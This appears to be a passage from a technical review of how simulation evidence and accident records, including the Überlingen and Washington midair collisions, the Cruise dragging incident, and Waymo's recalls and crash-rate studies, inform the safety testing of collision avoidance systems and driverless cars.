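AeroXplorer's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Pave the Way for Next Gen Collision Avoidance* quotes an unnamed FAA researcher as saying that aircraft without people on board can safely fly encounters too risky for crewed aircraft. Such flights would help developers check simulations of close encounters, but a collision could still injure people on the ground.

### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

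Car regulators accept that manufacturers cannot stage every dangerous situation on a track. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, allow manufacturers to use simulation as evidence if they can show that it is credible. Manufacturers must document the simulation's assumptions and limits, check that the software works correctly, compare its results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty. UN guidelines on assessing automated driving take a similar approach. The UN's 2026 regulation relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case, so authorities will have to judge simulation evidence as part of that case.

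A manufacturer that repeats only simulated collisions on the track can find the spurious ones, but not the collisions that the simulator missed. It should therefore also repeat tests that passed in simulation, especially those that came close to failing. It should report agreement on failures separately from agreement on passes, because a combined figure can hide missed collisions. If only 5 percent of the track tests ended in a collision, a simulator that never produces one would still agree with the track in 95 percent of tests.

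## What accidents in service show about earlier testing

A collision in service shows which failures the earlier tests missed or were not designed to find. Simulation could have missed a collision because the definition of the failure event did not include the harm, because the disturbance model gave the cause zero or unrealistically low probability, or because nobody simulated that kind of encounter. In some cases the designers knew about the weakness and had accepted it.

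### Überlingen: a pilot who goes the other way

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A controller, unaware of those advisories, had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed the controller. Both aircraft descended, and neither TCAS unit reversed its advisory.

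Any simulator would have counted this encounter as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), but a search could have produced it only if the simulated pilots could disobey, which they could not do in Lee and colleagues' searches.

A simulation should let pilots disobey advisories, and it should model disobedience as a sustained decision rather than random noise. Suppose crews fly against an advisory in 1 percent of encounters. If the model draws that decision once per encounter, the search can produce 20 seconds of flight in the wrong direction with a probability of 1 percent. If it draws the direction again every second, with the same 1 percent chance of error, those 20 seconds have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and a search for likely failures would never return them. The Tupolev's crew kept descending for one reason, the controller's instruction, so a realistic simulation needs a controller as well as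 pilots.

TCAS version 7.1 later addressed the failure to reverse. If one aircraft manoeuvres against its advisory, the new logic can reverse the other aircraft's advisory.

### Washington: a collision below the alerting limit

On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army helicopter at a height of about 278 feet, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. According to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the airliner's crew heard the alert "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact, when the aircraft were about one nautical mile apart. The airliner's collision avoidance system, TCAS, gave no instruction to climb or descend because it issues none below 900 feet during a descent, and the airliner was already at 448 feet. The helicopter had no collision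 avoidance system.

Wagner (2026) concluded in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that TCAS had worked as designed. Its designers had set the limits to avoid nuisance alerts. In early versions, aircraft waiting to take off triggered instructions to crews about to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes such alerts easier to prevent, but the NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the limits. ACAS Xa has the same limits.

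Testers did not need a search to learn that TCAS would be silent at 400 feet. Simulation could have shown how much collision risk remained as a result, provided the tester included encounters at that height. A tester looking only for faults in the logic might exclude all encounters below the altitude limit, because the system cannot act there, and this collision would be excluded with them.

Simulating the encounter also requires a realistic model of the local traffic. Katz and colleagues describe two kinds of encounter model. Engineers model the two flight paths jointly when the aircraft are in contact with controllers, because a controller's instructions affect both, and draw each path independently when the aircraft fly by sight. The Washington helicopter was in contact with the controller, but its crew had asked to keep clear of the airliner by sight. It was also following a published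 route that passed under the approach to the runway. A model fitted to nationwide traffic could include such encounters and still understate how often they happened at this airport.

After the accident, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment arrangements. It ran each one at least 100 times, varying the surveillance errors, and counted NMACs as failures. The simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts but obeyed every instruction, after the same delays as in Lee and colleagues' searches.

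| Change | Reduction in the risk of an NMAC |
|---|---|
| TCAS allowed to give instructions down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the airliner, with the same lower limit | More than 90% |
| A draft version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the airliner's TCAS unchanged | More than 50% |

These reductions apply to one encounter, which the laboratory already knew had ended in a collision. They do not show how many unnecessary instructions a lower limit would cause during normal landings. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. Many of those crews may have been keeping apart by sight, as the rules allowed, and an instruction to climb could have interrupted a safe landing.

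A better display might have helped even if it gave the pilots no instructions. Aircraft can broadcast their position about once a second through ADS-B Out, and others can receive it through ADS-B In. The NTSB calculated that an ADS-B In display with spoken alerts would have first warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than TCAS did. The helicopter's crew carried tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but their helmets could not receive the sound. Other Army pilots told investigators that they did not watch the tablets when flying low on these routes.

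### What the investigators asked for

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* attributes the accident mainly to failures outside the collision avoidance system. The probable cause includes the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, the FAA's failure to act on available data, and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The helicopter was also above the maximum altitude for its route. The limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft were a contributing factor.

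The NTSB nevertheless recommended large changes in equipment. It asked the FAA to:

- require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and retrofit it to existing ones
- study whether ACAS Xa could safely give alerts and instructions at lower altitudes
- require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever ADS-B Out is already compulsory
- require ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest controlled airspace, once RTCA has published the standard

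These recommendations were not binding, and two bills in the US Congress took them up differently. In a comparison of the bills, the NTSB noted that the ROTOR Act would require ADS-B In throughout the airspace the agency had recommended, while the ALERT Act would not. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section*, the ALERT Act would require the FAA to evaluate lower alerting limits for ACAS Xa. The NTSB argued in a letter that the bill fell short of the recommendations.

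ACAS Xa had no service record for investigators to examine. No operational system was in use when the NTSB completed its report in January 2026, more than seven years after RTCA accepted the standard.

### Monitoring advisories in service

Each time TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it also broadcasts the advisory and information about the intruder. Katz and colleagues explain that regulators, airlines and researchers collect these messages to look for faults in the logic, the procedures or the pilots' training. One US programme, the TCAS Operational Performance Assessment, combines these broadcasts with surveillance data on nearby aircraft, so analysts can reconstruct what led to an advisory and what followed.

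Such monitoring can miss a danger, as data from Washington show. Between February 2020 and February 2025, there were 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257. But TCAS gives no resolution advisories in the last 900 feet of a descent, where airliners passed close to helicopters on the river route. The low rate was therefore poor evidence that those approaches were safe.

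Traffic alerts, which continue below 900 feet, gave a stronger warning. From 2021 to 2024, helicopters triggered 5,328 recorded traffic alerts in airliners near the airport, but only 78 resolution advisories. The count of traffic alerts is incomplete because, according to the NTSB, only about 42 percent of flights in the national data programme record them.

Analysts also have to identify the other aircraft. Using broadcasts from April 2023 to March 2025, MIT Lincoln Laboratory examined 366 resolution advisories within 10 nautical miles of the airport and confidently identified the other aircraft in 123. Of those, 56 were helicopters, nearly all of them police or medical. Yet military helicopters made 79 percent of the flights on the nearby helicopter routes in a separate 13-month count. Either military helicopters triggered few advisories or the analysis tended not to identify them.

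Voluntary reports were no substitute. The Army's near-miss database had no entries for the area around the airport, although in less than five years airline pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls there between airliners and helicopters.

Position data record close encounters whether or not a system alerts, so they avoid the main weakness of advisory counts. In 85 of the 15,214 encounters around Washington, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Testers could start a search from such encounters, then vary the helicopter's height or the timing of a turn to see which encounters nearly became collisions. The FAA's systems already recorded the distances, but the NTSB found that nobody routinely combined these records for analysis. It recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database.

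### Cruise: harm after the first contact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of one of Cruise's driverless taxis. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath, as Liu and colleagues recount. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month, explaining that the software had misclassified the contact as a side impact and so tried to pull out of traffic.

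A search that ends each run at contact could not have found this failure. Sorting results by fault might also have hidden it. A tester could reasonably class the first impact as unavoidable and discard the run, even though the taxi could have avoided the dragging by staying where it was.

A tester could find such failures by starting the simulation at the moment of contact instead of waiting for a search to produce a collision. The simulator would have to reproduce the sensor readings from the impact. If the software simply received as input that the taxi had hit a pedestrian from the front, it could not make the mistake that led to the dragging.

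### Waymo's recalls

Waymo recalled its driverless cars several times in 2024 and 2025 to correct their software. A software recall covers every car that runs the affected version, so the rising numbers of recalled cars below mainly reflect a growing fleet. The last column lists the minimum a simulation would have needed to reveal each problem.

| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | What the simulation needed |
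|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup, which a tow truck was pulling at an angle | Vehicles that point one way and move another |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley | Fixed objects close to the car's path |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates and chains across the roadway | Thin barriers, and realistic sensor data if detection was the problem |
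| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children | A failure event that includes illegal passing |

In the first case, Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the towed pickup would move. Both cars hit it within minutes of each other. A fault that may never have appeared in millions of miles can therefore cause several collisions in quick succession when every car in a fleet runs the same software.

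Before the June 2024 recall, Waymo's software had given the pole too low a "damage score", a measure of how harmful hitting an object would be. The company corrected the score and added a hard road edge to its map of the alley. Many of the driving search experiments vary only other road users or the errors in their measured positions, so they could run for years without finding a fault in how the software treats poles.

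Even a thorough search for collisions could miss cars that illegally pass stopped school buses. Such a car usually hits nobody, and its distance from the nearest child may look safe, but a child could step out from in front of the bus. To catch the problem, a tester would have to count the illegal pass itself as a failure or simulate many children who might cross. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo updated its software. A company that retests only the recorded incidents may fix those and miss other versions of the same problem.

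These recalls show which conditions a test would have needed to include to reveal the failures, but they don't show what Waymo tested. Its engineers may have simulated poles and school buses extensively without including those conditions.

### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

A recall shows that a fault exists, but not whether the cars crash more often than human drivers do. In 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles in four US cities with human crash rates, adjusted for where its cars drove. They estimated that its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a serious or fatal injury. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles, and found 88 percent fewer for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury. Insurance claims are a useful second source because they do not depend on police reports, but neither comparison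 is independent, since Waymo took part in both.

Fatal crashes are still too rare for a comparison of this size. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) cites a rate for human drivers, taken from an earlier study, of one death per 108 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about half a death in 56.7 million miles. The automated cars would have to drive about 324 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is lower.

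Comparisons also depend on which crashes are counted. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite one study in which Google's early self-driving cars had 2.19 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 6.06 for human drivers. They also cite a study that found automated cars crashed more often per mile than human drivers. As with the Autoware estimate, a fair comparison has to count minor scrapes the same way for both.

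Abdel-Aty and Ding, at the University of Central Florida, compared the circumstances of crashes involving automated and human-driven cars. They matched each of 548 automated-car crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven cars at the same or a similar location, on the same day of the week and at a similar time. The odds that a crash involved an automated car were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk, and about twice as high when the vehicle was turning. The odds were lower for crashes in rain, rear-end crashes and several other circumstances.

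The study includes only crashes, so it cannot support the authors' conclusion that automated cars are generally safer. It can show how the crashes of automated and human-driven cars differ, but not how often either kind happens. Suppose human drivers crash 20 times per million miles both in daylight and at dusk, while an automated car crashes once in daylight and four times at dusk. If both do the same share of their driving at dusk, the odds ratio for dusk is 4, even though the automated car crashes one-fifth as often as human drivers at dusk. The finding about dusk is still useful to testers because it suggests that simulated cameras should be tested in low sun and quickly changing light.

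### Whether most crashes happen in ordinary conditions

Liu and colleagues state in their 2026 framework that over 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes occur without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should not concentrate mainly on rare cases. They cite Abdel-Aty and Ding, whose full data set covers 2,100 crashes.

The figure appears to combine two results. About 5 percent of the crashes happened at roadworks or where an earlier incident had disrupted traffic, and Abdel-Aty and Ding attribute 1.8 percent to inattention or poor driving. If the groups don't overlap, about 93 percent of the crashes remain. A crash in heavy rain at dusk can count as ordinary by this definition. Only 73 percent of the crashes happened in clear weather, so also excluding bad weather would bring the figure well below 90 percent.

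The data are also a poor guide to faults in driverless software. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved cars with driver assistance, in which a person is still responsible for driving. Some of the other cars were under human control at the time. In the 319 rear-end crashes between an automated car and a human-driven one, the human-driven car hit the automated one in 252. In the other 67, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead, but a person was driving the automated car in 72 percent of these. That leaves about 19 crashes in which an automated car hit the vehicle ahead while its software was driving.

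Unusual conditions could still deserve substantial testing even if 93 percent of crashes do happen in ordinary ones, because most driving happens in ordinary conditions too. If roadworks and similar disruptions made up 1 percent of the miles and 7 percent of the crashes, each of those miles would be about seven times as dangerous as an ordinary one. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's data, roadworks and earlier incidents account for about 5 percent of crashes involving automation but only 1.3 percent of crashes involving human drivers. This could mean that automated cars handle disruptions relatively badly, or that they encounter more of them.

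Liu and colleagues are right that a vehicle has to handle routine driving before success in exotic situations means much. In their tests, Autoware had collisions during ordinary left turns by other vehicles. But a crash that looks ordinary in a report can still result from a very rare combination of circumstances. If ten independent circumstances each occur 30 percent of the time, all ten occur together about once in 170,000 cases. A crash report might record clear weather, a dry road and a car changing lanes, but leave out the exact gap, the other driver's hesitation and half a second of error in the automated car's tracking.

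Waymo's collisions with the towed pickup fit this description. A form that recorded only the weather and the type of road would not show that the pickup was facing one way and moving another. In the search experiments on the commercial truck planner, the cut-in was also a common manoeuvre, and only particular sequences of position errors turned it into a collision. A tester looking for rare failures can therefore start from everyday traffic, rather than blizzards or overturned lorries, and search for the small, plausible changes that make it dangerous.
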